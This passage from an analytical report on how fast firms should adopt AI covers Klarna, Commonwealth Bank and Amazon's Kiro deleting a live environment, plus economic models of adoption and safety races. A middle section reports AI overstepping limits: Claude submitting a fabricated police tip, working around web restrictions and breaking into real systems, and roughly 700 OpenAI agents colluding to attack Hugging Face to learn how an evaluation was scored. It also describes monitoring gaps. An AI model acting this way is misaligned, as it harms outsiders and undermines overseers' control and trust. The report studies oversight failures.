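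Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described work as having three boundaries, past which the firm goes bankrupt, its staff have more work than they can bear, or accidents happen. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move the work toward the accident boundary. People rarely notice how close they are to it, because in a system with several layers of protection, skipping one usually has no visible effect. Each person may be relying on a safeguard that somebody else has already dropped.

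The allegations against Zillow match this closely. Under pressure to catch up, managers allegedly raised offers and then tried to recover the money by paying contractors less, which left more unsold houses exposed to a change in prices. Cutting renovation work to meet a target also resembles the capability trap. At Tesla the boundary was obvious because the line stopped. NUMMI's cord was designed to have a similar effect, by making everyone notice a small defect. Knight had the layers of protection, but the SEC's order doesn't describe the cost pressure or workload behind the firm's decisions, so calling the accident drift is partly a guess.

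Both theories are easy to apply after an accident, when almost any past compromise can look like a step toward it. Measurements from before the accident would be more convincing. For instance, if Knight had recorded how often a second technician checked new code, a steady decline over several years would have been evidence of drift.

### What case histories leave out

Suppose 1,000 firms automate, 900 quickly and 100 slowly, and 5 percent of each group fail badly. Of the 50 failures historians could write about, 45 would be at firms that moved quickly, even though speed made no difference. Four fast failures therefore can't show that moving quickly is dangerous. One would also need to know how many firms moved quickly and did well, and few people write books about those. Most people who have heard of Hamtramck know about its robots painting each other instead of the cars. Tesla's welding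 robots, which worked, are much less famous than its robot that dropped pieces of fluff. Plant-level averages avoid this problem by including the successes, though they can't show the order in which things went wrong.

These cases also leave out quiet failures. In all four, the firm itself lost money or production, which gave shareholders, regulators or journalists a reason to investigate. If a faulty system had underpaid thousands of insurance customers by $40 each, there might be no court order or earnings call that mentioned it. Case histories may therefore overstate the danger of spectacular failures and understate the danger of failures that harm people outside the firm.

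The people who explain a failure also have a stake in the explanation. Barton blamed forecasting, while shareholders suing Zillow had reason to blame its managers. The SEC's order focuses on missing controls because the agency was enforcing a rule about controls.

Hindsight makes all of this look more obvious than it was. In experiments by Baruch Fischhoff (1975), people who had been told how a historical episode ended rated that ending as more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know. Knight's 97 emails look damning to anyone who knows what happened at 9:30, but the SEC doesn't report how many automatic emails the same staff received on ordinary mornings. Ignoring them was reasonable if harmless faults produced a hundred a day, and Knight's mistake was then not having proper alerts. But if these were the first in months, somebody missed a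 plain warning.

A fairer study would choose firms before the outcome was known. It could take every broker that prepared for the August 1, 2012 launch of the exchange's new program and compare how each one installed its code, who checked it and how quickly someone could have shut it off. If most of them had been as careless as Knight but got lucky, the accident would be evidence more of a problem in the industry than of one at Knight alone.

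## Failures and reversals in AI deployment, 2025 and 2026

Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Amazon all had problems with AI they had deployed. Each lost far less than Zillow or Knight Capital did, and each responded by bringing back people or adding checks. A firm can respond only after someone notices the problem, so how these firms found out, and how long it took, is evidence about whether firms are monitoring their AI.

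### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's models at the start of 2024. In its first month, the chatbot handled two-thirds of customer chats according to Gizmodo, or 75 percent according to Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*, which reports about 2.3 million conversations. Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company had also stopped hiring, and by December 2024 its headcount had fallen 22 percent to 3,500, mostly because Klarna didn't replace people who left. Fortune (2024) reported these figures from an interview with Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski.

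In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. Tech.co links the change of course to reports of dissatisfied customers. Klarna didn't say how often the chatbot was wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether it gave bad answers or just annoyed people who wanted to talk to a human.

The early figures were a poor guide to quality. If the chatbot had all 2.3 million conversations in one month, each of the 700 agents it stood in for would have had to handle about 3,300, or one every three minutes of the working day. Agents can handle several chats at once, but the chatbot was probably taking mostly short, easy ones. The number of chats is therefore weak evidence of how well it served customers with harder problems, such as a disputed refund.

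Klarna's return to human service was also smaller than the headlines suggested. It promised that customers could always reach a person, and it began testing remote workers who choose their own hours. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna hoped these workers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" it was outsourcing to. Thousands of people had therefore been answering customers all along, and the recruits were meant to replace them rather than the chatbot. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still "AI-first" and was not replacing most employees who left.

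### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. Information Age reported that the bank reversed the decision in August and admitted an error.

The bank's staff were the first to notice the problem, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. Their union called the bank's explanation an "outright lie" and took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, according to National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*. The bank then conceded that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", as quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. It let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move elsewhere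 in the bank or leave. The Market Online reports that the bank also started a review of its internal processes.

The bank had said that the bot cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to Telecom Live's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The bank and the union could both have been right. If staff used to take 50,000 calls a week, demand grew by 10 percent and the bot answered 2,000, staff would face 53,000 calls even though the bot worked. The bank's figure was also weak support for the cuts. Divided among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine a day each, which seems like a light load for a call center, though the 45 may have had other duties.

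The fault here was in the staffing decision, and it could be found without checking the bot's answers. The bank reversed the job cuts but kept the automation. The dispute did not cover whether the bot gave callers correct information.

### Amazon's coding agent

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported in 2026 that the outage happened because Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" after engineers let it make changes. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving Amazon's AI tools, which Amazon says didn't affect any customer-facing AWS service.

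Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI.

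The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved, and the Financial Times's sources agree that permissions were part of the problem. In the newspaper's story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees say Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default, but this engineer had broader permissions than expected. In both incidents, the engineers made changes without a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires. A colleague asked to approve the deletion of a live environment might well have questioned it.

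Unnoticed access settings are an unmanaged risk, whichever label is used. They are also an old kind of error, and a slower rollout of Kiro might not have exposed them. The missing second approval resembles the failure at Knight Capital, where no one checked the technician's work.

Amazon could test its claim that the involvement of AI was a "coincidence" by comparing agents' share of changes to live systems with their share of outages. Equal shares would make the involvement of AI unremarkable. But if agents make 0.2 percent of the changes and cause 2 percent of the outages, a change made by an agent is about ten times as likely to cause an outage as one made by a person. Comparing changes of similar difficulty would make the test fairer.

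A later Financial Times report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, says several Amazon engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in the number of urgent incidents their units dealt with each day. Having fewer people to check changes would have much the same effect as having more changes to check, and an outsider can't separate the two. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the company added "numerous safeguards".

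### Developers and their own agents

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank were AI customers and may have lacked the skill to check the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI build the models and employ many of the people who know most about how models fail. If skill were enough, Anthropic and OpenAI should catch their own agents' mistakes quickly.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting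 forms. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic discovered Claude's false homicide tip on September 28 and told the Philadelphia police on October 7, according to the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about the tip and found it in the records of the website that received it, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam filter had prevented any harm, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable".

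Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude ran commands on outside servers, accessed data without the required payment or permission, or got around limits on what it could fetch from the web. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and said that in most cases Claude had worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

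In July, Anthropic had already scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for more serious incidents and found three in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. The organization that built the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across records the scan had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then describes a search of about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those.

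Reading the flagged records by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about 77 years of full-time work, so AI clearly added checking capacity in this case. It is harder to tell what share of the serious cases it caught. The search found all four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious, but a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four one time in 16. The reviewer was also a Claude model reading the work of other Claude models, so it may share their blind spots.

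Less than three weeks after publishing that result, Anthropic discovered the police tip. The discovery is consistent with the result, because the search was for incidents at least as serious as the break-ins. But such a search finds the kinds of fault a firm has thought to look for, and an earlier fix has the same limit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that blocks a model in real time when it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. In the police case, web access was part of the assignment, so that system would probably not have flagged anything.

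After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It also built tools that blocked every case it had described. Blocking them was a necessary test but an easy one, because the builders already knew the cases.

OpenAI's most serious incident came in July 2026, the same month as the false tip, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. For estimating risk, the number of agents that joined matters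 more than their goal, because it shows that agents' failures can be highly correlated.

In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported that outside researchers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents as it stood in July. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company temporarily paused frontier training, that this training now runs without live internet access, and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. Each model also needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

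OpenAI can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This would have helped at Knight Capital, where staff could see that something was wrong, but not with a false tip that nobody had noticed. OpenAI could show whether its new monitoring detects more by letting the same researchers test it again.

These incidents are a poor guide to how often an ordinary firm's AI misbehaves. Developers run unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off, on tests that reward breaking into systems. They also have far more activity to watch than an insurer does, though the insurer is unlikely to search its records as hard. The developers' experience suggests that expertise helps a company find faults once it looks, but gives much less reason to think the company will look in the right place in time.

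### The outages of November 2026

AI is easy to blame for failures it didn't cause. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had technology outages. The FAA outage led to the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years. The day after the last outage, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) addressed a question many people were asking.

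An "AI-driven" outage could mean that an agent made the faulty change, AI wrote the faulty code, or AI created work that people then got wrong. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, found no evidence for the first two. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer, and said the cause was not "AI / agents". JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

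One case provides some evidence for the third meaning. AI had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organizations were hurrying to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said this patching had left some systems unable to restart, including at the NSA. The agency said only that its network went down during scheduled maintenance.

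AI used outside a firm can indirectly strain the firm's monitoring capacity. When AI helps outsiders find software flaws faster, the firm has more patches to test, even if it uses no AI itself. Installing patches untested can cause an outage, but waiting leaves known flaws open. A firm whose technicians are already behind on reviewing its own AI may have to choose between that work and testing patches.

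Seven outages in seven days could be due to chance, depending on how common outages are. If outages big enough to make the news happened at random, twice a week on average, the chance of at least one calendar week in a year having seven or more would be about one in five. The twice-a-week rate is invented, and journalists also report outages more readily once people are talking about them. The cluster alone is therefore no reason to think AI played a part. AI may still have played a part at JPMorgan Chase or Apple, neither of which gave the Associated Press any further explanation.

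### What incident counts leave out

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Its entry on the Amazon outage includes both the press reports and Amazon's rebuttal. This helps readers judge the case, but anyone counting entries must decide whether to include the outage, which affects the total.

Even with perfect agreement about causes, a count mixes several things together:

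reported incidents = AI uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

In this invented example, AI spreads, gets safer and draws more attention from journalists.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Failures per 1,000 uses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share reported | 5% | 10% |
| Reported incidents | 50 | 150 |

Reported incidents triple, although each use is half as likely to fail as before. Total failures rise by half, so people outside these firms have some reason for concern. A database would show only the reported incidents in the last row.

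Incident counts can also miss risk that is building up. The invented insurer's 96 unreviewed uses of AI would add nothing to a database until one of them failed and someone outside the firm heard about it. The dates of recorded incidents may also mislead. Anthropic's January break-in became public in September, so a chart by disclosure date would place it eight months late. A company that searches hard for incidents also adds more to the count, so it looks worse than one that doesn't search.

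A rate per deployment would fix some of this, but it needs a count of deployments, which news reports can't supply. Researchers can calculate crashes per mile for Waymo's robotaxis and compare them with those of human drivers, because US regulators collect crash reports and Waymo publishes the number of miles its cars drive. Office AI has no equivalent public figure. Incidents could be divided by the Census Bureau's estimate of the number of firms that use AI, but that rate would rise if each firm simply used more AI. Vendors and large users have better figures. Amazon presumably knows how many changes Kiro has made, and a bank could extend its model inventory to cover its agents.

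Even a reliable overall failure rate wouldn't show whether unmanaged risk is accumulating, because that would require separate rates for reviewed and unreviewed uses and a count of the unreviewed uses.

### Haste or self-correction?

Commonwealth Bank is the clearest case of haste. It declared 45 jobs unnecessary and learned within weeks that it still needed the people. It could have avoided this by keeping them for those weeks and watching the call figures. Klarna's chief executive said the company had weighed cost too heavily. Klarna might have caught the drop in quality sooner by comparing how well the chatbot and human agents resolved similar complaints, which would have required extra checking more than a slower launch.

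In the same cases, firms also corrected themselves at moderate cost. Klarna kept its chatbot for the work it did well. The bank's employees got their jobs back before most people had heard of the dispute. A firm that tries AI, finds a limit and retreats has learned something it might not have learned from planning. If there were no reversals, that would suggest that firms were too timid or weren't admitting mistakes.

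How quickly the correction came depended a lot on who felt the fault.

| Fault | How it came to light | Time until the firm found or admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro deleted a live environment | A service stopped working | Probably minutes |
| Commonwealth Bank cut jobs it still needed | Staff were working overtime, and their union objected | About a month |
| Claude sent a false tip to the police | Anthropic discovered it | 72 days |
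| Claude broke into a real system in January | Anthropic was gathering records for METR | About seven months |
| Klarna's service got worse | Customers complained, and the chief executive conceded it | Up to 15 months |

Five cases are far too few to establish a rule, and Klarna's managers may have known long before they said so. Still, the order makes sense, because an outage or a staff shortage disrupts the firm's own work, whereas a false tip, a break-in or a bad answer mostly harms others, and the firm can carry on without noticing.

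As with the older case histories, the cases that became public aren't typical. Commonwealth Bank had a union that could go to a tribunal, and Klarna had a chief executive who readily gives interviews. Fortune's article on Klarna cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. If firms stopped or repaired most of the others, self-correction is routine and more common than news coverage suggests. But firms may be using a lot of AI that they have lost interest in checking, if they left those projects running because nobody wanted to admit the failure.

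The Philadelphia police could complain about the delay only because Anthropic had searched its records and told them. A firm that kept no such records, or never reviewed them, would have had no known failure to report, and the tip would still be among the spam.

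## Models of how fast adoption should go

The invented insurer adds 20 uses of AI a month and reviews 12, but it may still be right to keep that pace, because slowing to 12 would mean giving up whatever the other eight are worth. A gap between adoption and monitoring is a mistake only if slower adoption would have been better overall. Economists have modeled how fast to adopt a new technology, mostly for whole economies, and they disagree mainly about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

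### Waiting to see whether disaster comes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. A disaster, if one happens, starts at a random date, and from then on each sector using the new technology suffers damage. Some of these sectors then turn out to be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of language models even after learning that students do worse with them.

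Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. The paper's illustration starts with a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without one, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. In the model, society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

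The 2023 working paper gives the threshold L, the most damage a sector could face and still be right to adopt. Rearranged, it is:

L = α + (ρ − gN) × [(α − O/N) / h − (O/N) / (ρ − gO)]

Here α is how well the new technology suits the sector, O/N is the old technology's quality divided by the new one's, ρ is the discount rate, and gO and gN are the yearly growth rates of the old and new technologies. The disaster term h is the chance that the technology is dangerous, times the yearly rate at which disasters arrive, times the chance that a sector can't switch back.

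Suppose α is 1, the new technology is 1.5 times as good as the old, the discount rate is 5 percent, the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and h is 0.01. The bracket is then 33.3 minus 22.2, or 11.1. If the new technology grows at 3 percent a year, L is 1 + 0.02 × 11.1, or about 1.22. At 4 percent, L is about 1.11. A sector should adopt if a disaster would cost it less each year than L times its output. If sectors' damages are spread evenly between one and five times their output, as in the paper's illustration, about 6 percent of sectors should adopt in the first case and 3 percent in the second.

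### Why faster progress can argue for delay

Counterintuitively, a technology that improves faster may need to spread more slowly. For example, a sector might produce 100 a year with the old technology and 150 with the new, while a disaster would cause damage of 1.2 times the new output, or 180. Adopting now would gain 50 a year.

A sector stuck with the technology after a disaster would lose the 100 it could have produced the old way and suffer 30 more in damage than it produces. Both amounts grow over time. At 3 percent growth, the two losses are worth about 3,300 and 1,500 today. Multiplying their sum by the disaster term of 0.01 gives an expected loss of 48 a year, slightly less than the gain of 50, so the sector should adopt. At 4 percent growth, the second loss doubles to 3,000 because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. The expected loss rises to 63, so the sector should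 wait. Fast growth also puts more of the technology's value far in the future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it.

This comparison holds the new technology's lead fixed at 1.5. A faster technology also builds its lead sooner, which favors adoption early on. In the paper's illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. But under the same formula, the first sectors adopt the faster technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18.

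The paradox applies only where the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. Where the damage would be smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress justifies faster adoption. Most of the insurer's uses probably fall in this second group, since a bad marketing email does less harm than the emails do good. The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they depend on guesses about the disaster. The model also can't handle a technology whose output grows as fast as the discount rate.

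### Learning by using it

In that model, a disaster is equally likely to become apparent whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it suits AI. Effects on jobs, schooling and misinformation are hard to see until many people use a system. If people learn about harm only by using the technology, they gain no information about it by delaying adoption.

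Gans's model has two periods. Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 3 if AI turns out to be harmful. Results in the second period count 90 percent as much as results in the first. Wider use in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm, and full use reveals it for certain. The table shows how much AI to use in the first period.

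| Chance that AI is harmful | If use teaches nothing | If use reveals harm and people can undo it | If use reveals harm but people can't undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All | All | 59% |
| 35% | None | All | 46% |
| 45% | None | All | None |
| 55% | None | None | None |

If AI has a 45 percent chance of proving harmful, full use has an expected loss of 0.35 in the first period. But people stop using AI if it proves harmful, and the 55 percent chance that it proves harmless and brings another benefit of 1 in the second period is worth about 0.5 now. This exceeds the expected first-period loss, so the experiment is worthwhile.

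When people can't undo their use, full adoption reveals the harm too late to avoid it. If they initially put the chance of harm at 30 percent, they should hold back some use. If they put it at 35 percent, they should try some use when they would otherwise have tried none. Irreversibility can therefore justify either more caution or more experimentation, depending on how likely people first thought harm was.

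With these numbers, reversible use is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is 49 percent or less. In Gans's 2024 draft, the formula for this limit has a minus sign where the draft's own algebra gives a plus. That error would raise the limit to 90 percent and make the case for speed look far stronger than it is.

### How large a trial needs to be

People can learn about AI's risks from limited use. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) includes such a test in its model, where early users each reveal more than later ones. Under one setting of its formula, if 10,000 users are certain to reveal a system's risks, 2,500 have a 50 percent chance of revealing them and 100 have a 10 percent chance. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its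 Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real test of this kind.

A few thousand cases are usually enough to reveal a chatbot fault that affects one in 1,000, as with the insurer's samples of claims summaries, and running many more would add little evidence about whether the fault exists. But a small trial can miss harm that takes years to appear or appears only at scale. For example, fraudsters may not bother to learn how to fool a chatbot until most insurers use one.

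A firm may also have selfish reasons to start small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying AI now, running a pilot and waiting, in a model that leaves out harm to anyone else. A firm that deploys now may build a system that can't take full advantage of later AI models. In one example, AI is expected to become 1.8 times as good by the next period, and the installed system captures only 20 percent of the improvement. Deploying is then worth −0.10, waiting 0.01 and a pilot 0.12. If AI becomes 2.4 times as good instead, deploying is worth 0.02 and a pilot 0.73. But if AI becomes 1.8 times as good and the system captures 80 percent of the improvement, deploying is worth 0.36 and is the best choice.

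These values are invented, and Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI. The useful point is that a pilot is worthwhile only if its lessons still apply after the firm replaces the model. A polished demonstration probably doesn't teach such lessons, but a pilot can if it shows the firm how to measure errors or which exceptions need a person. Both lessons also add to the firm's monitoring capacity.

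### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning about a technology both by using it and by waiting. In the model, a firm can scale the technology up but never back down. The firm is more eager to scale up than the regulator because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm, and it may also know things the regulator doesn't.

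Their solution is a cap on how far the firm may take adoption by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given the evidence so far, and sets the next cap as new evidence arrives.

For example, the insurer's board could cap the chatbot at 5 percent of claims in January. Senior handlers would recheck a sample in March. If they found few errors, the board would raise the cap to 20 percent in April; otherwise, it would keep the cap at 5 percent.

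If the department knows nothing that the board doesn't, it goes up to the cap, which is what the board would have chosen. If it knows more, it may go slower. Because the department is keener to adopt than the board, the board would also want to slow down whenever the department does. The board therefore does at least as well, on average, as if it had run the rollout itself. No other rule can guarantee more, because the department might have no extra knowledge. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among rules with this guarantee, the cap is the only one that the regulator never has reason to replace later.

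The guarantee covers only the worst case, so another rule might do better on average. It also depends on the department being keener on AI than the board. If the insurer blames its managers for every AI error and gives them no credit for savings, they may stay below the cap out of fear, which would leave the board worse off. The theorem also does not determine how high the cap should be.

Koh and Sanguanmoo add that going slowly gives people time to make a technology safer as well as to learn about it. At the insurer, it would give the two reviewers time to catch up. Still, in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI hadn't caused significant harm and scaling it up had taught people a lot.

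### Three questions about each use

A firm can't estimate most of the quantities in these models. But it can ask whether it could undo a use of AI, whether running it would reveal its faults, and who would bear the loss. The insurer's answers might look like this:

| Use | Can the insurer undo it? | Does running it reveal faults? | Who bears most of the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices to orders | Yes, until it pays | Yes, because suppliers complain | The insurer |
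| Summarizing claims letters | Usually, if it keeps the letters | Only if someone compares the two | Customers |
| Refusing claims without review | Sometimes, but a customer may have gone without treatment | Rarely, because many people never appeal | Customers |
| Replacing its claims handlers | Not quickly | Slowly, as unusual claims go wrong | Both |

The case for adopting AI quickly is strong for matching invoices but weak for refusing claims, so a single pace would not suit both.

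### Can the firm undo it?

Most of what agents do seems easy to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its Claude models. Only 0.8 percent of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. However, Claude made these judgments by looking at one action at a time, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. A firm could hold those eight for approval and let the agent carry out the rest on its own.

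Reversing a whole deployment is harder than reversing a single action, because the firm needs people who can still do the work. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank could retreat partly because they still had such people or could hire them. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models how people can lose this ability. In the model, heavy AI use wears down their capacity to handle unfamiliar problems, and past a certain point the capacity collapses. Users adopt more AI than is good for society because they value that capacity less than society does. A use of AI that the insurer could easily undo this year may therefore be much harder to undo in five years.

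### Would anyone notice?

Gans's model assumes that someone is looking for harm, so wider use makes finding it more likely. The insurer's unreviewed uses don't meet that condition. If the case for speed rests on learning, it should be weaker where monitoring is poor. This is an inference from the model, not one of Gans's results, but a small change to the model shows how much monitoring matters.

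In the earlier case with a 45 percent chance of harm, full use was worthwhile as an experiment. If people notice harm only some of the time and otherwise carry on, the experiment is worthwhile only when they have at least an 82 percent chance of noticing. Below that, they are too likely to keep using something harmful in the second period, and they would do better not to start.

A firm that isn't looking for harm can also wrongly conclude from a lack of bad news that a use of AI is safe. Suppose a use has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, and the insurer would notice harm only one time in ten. After a period with no bad news, the chance that the use is harmful is still about 28 percent. A manager who assumes the insurer would have noticed any harm would put that chance at zero and expand the use.

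Poor monitoring also weakens the case for waiting, if the point of waiting is to learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the journal's summary of Gans's argument, notes that a pause makes sense only if people learn about the harms during it. An insurer that delays its claims agent for six months without testing it on old claims learns nothing and only postpones both the benefit and the harm. If the insurer would learn nothing from either using AI or waiting, it has to rely on what it already knows, which still favors using AI for marketing emails but not for refusing claims.

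### Who bears the loss?

Gans's planner stops as soon as harm appears. In the example above, a firm that keeps the whole benefit but bears less than a third of the damage would continue. Such a firm would learn more from better monitoring but still wouldn't stop. The insurer likewise profited from leaving its claims agent unchecked.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt too early for the same reason. In one illustration, firms in a sector where a disaster would cost four times output bear only half that cost. By the paper's formula, adoption is complete in every sector after about 30 or 40 years, depending on how fast the technology grows, instead of the 40 or 60 that would be best for society. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from the disinformation that makes its sector one of the most dangerous places to use AI.

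Guerreiro and colleagues show that making firms pay for the damage fails as a remedy if developers are too optimistic, because they don't expect to have to pay. They propose that a regulator either let a product go straight to the public or require a small test first, then use the results to decide whether to allow a full release. That might suit a powerful new model, but it would be far too slow for 20 new uses a month at every insurer. Someone inside each firm would therefore have to decide whether a trial had gone well enough to expand, and would need the authority to say no.

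## Models of competition and safety investment

A manager who refuses to expand an AI system may lose customers to a rival that expands its own. Economic models give different results on whether such competition makes firms cut safety. In models of a race to build powerful AI, developers take more risk than they would if they could all agree to slow down. But in a model of ordinary firms that buy AI and sell to customers, competition makes firms spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profits. The results differ mainly because of different assumptions about who suffers when AI fails and what a firm gains by being first.

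### The race argument

The argument that a race lowers safety has three premises: safety work slows development, the first to finish gains the most, and the harm is shared. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, discuss all three in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*.

Safety work slows development because testing, collecting better data and studying a system's social effects take time and staff. Some safety work also speeds up development, but the argument still holds if an hour of it adds less speed than an hour of other work.

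The first company to enter a market may win customers who then find it hard to switch, and it can hire researchers and buy chips before they become scarce. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not be an advantage in AI. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues describe their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

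A company that cuts corners on safety bears only part of the resulting harm. A disaster could ruin every developer, including the careful ones, or the harm could fall on outsiders, such as a defendant whom a court treats more harshly because of a biased risk score.

Suppose one developer skips some testing to release a month earlier. Its rivals are now less likely to win the race, so they skip testing too. They all end up with riskier systems and about the same chances of winning as before, and each would have preferred that nobody had skipped any testing.

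Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies for more of the harm they cause. If so, the three premises lead to a dangerous race only where such penalties are weak.

### A race in numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models the argument as a game between n teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, while a disaster leaves every team with 0.

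Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

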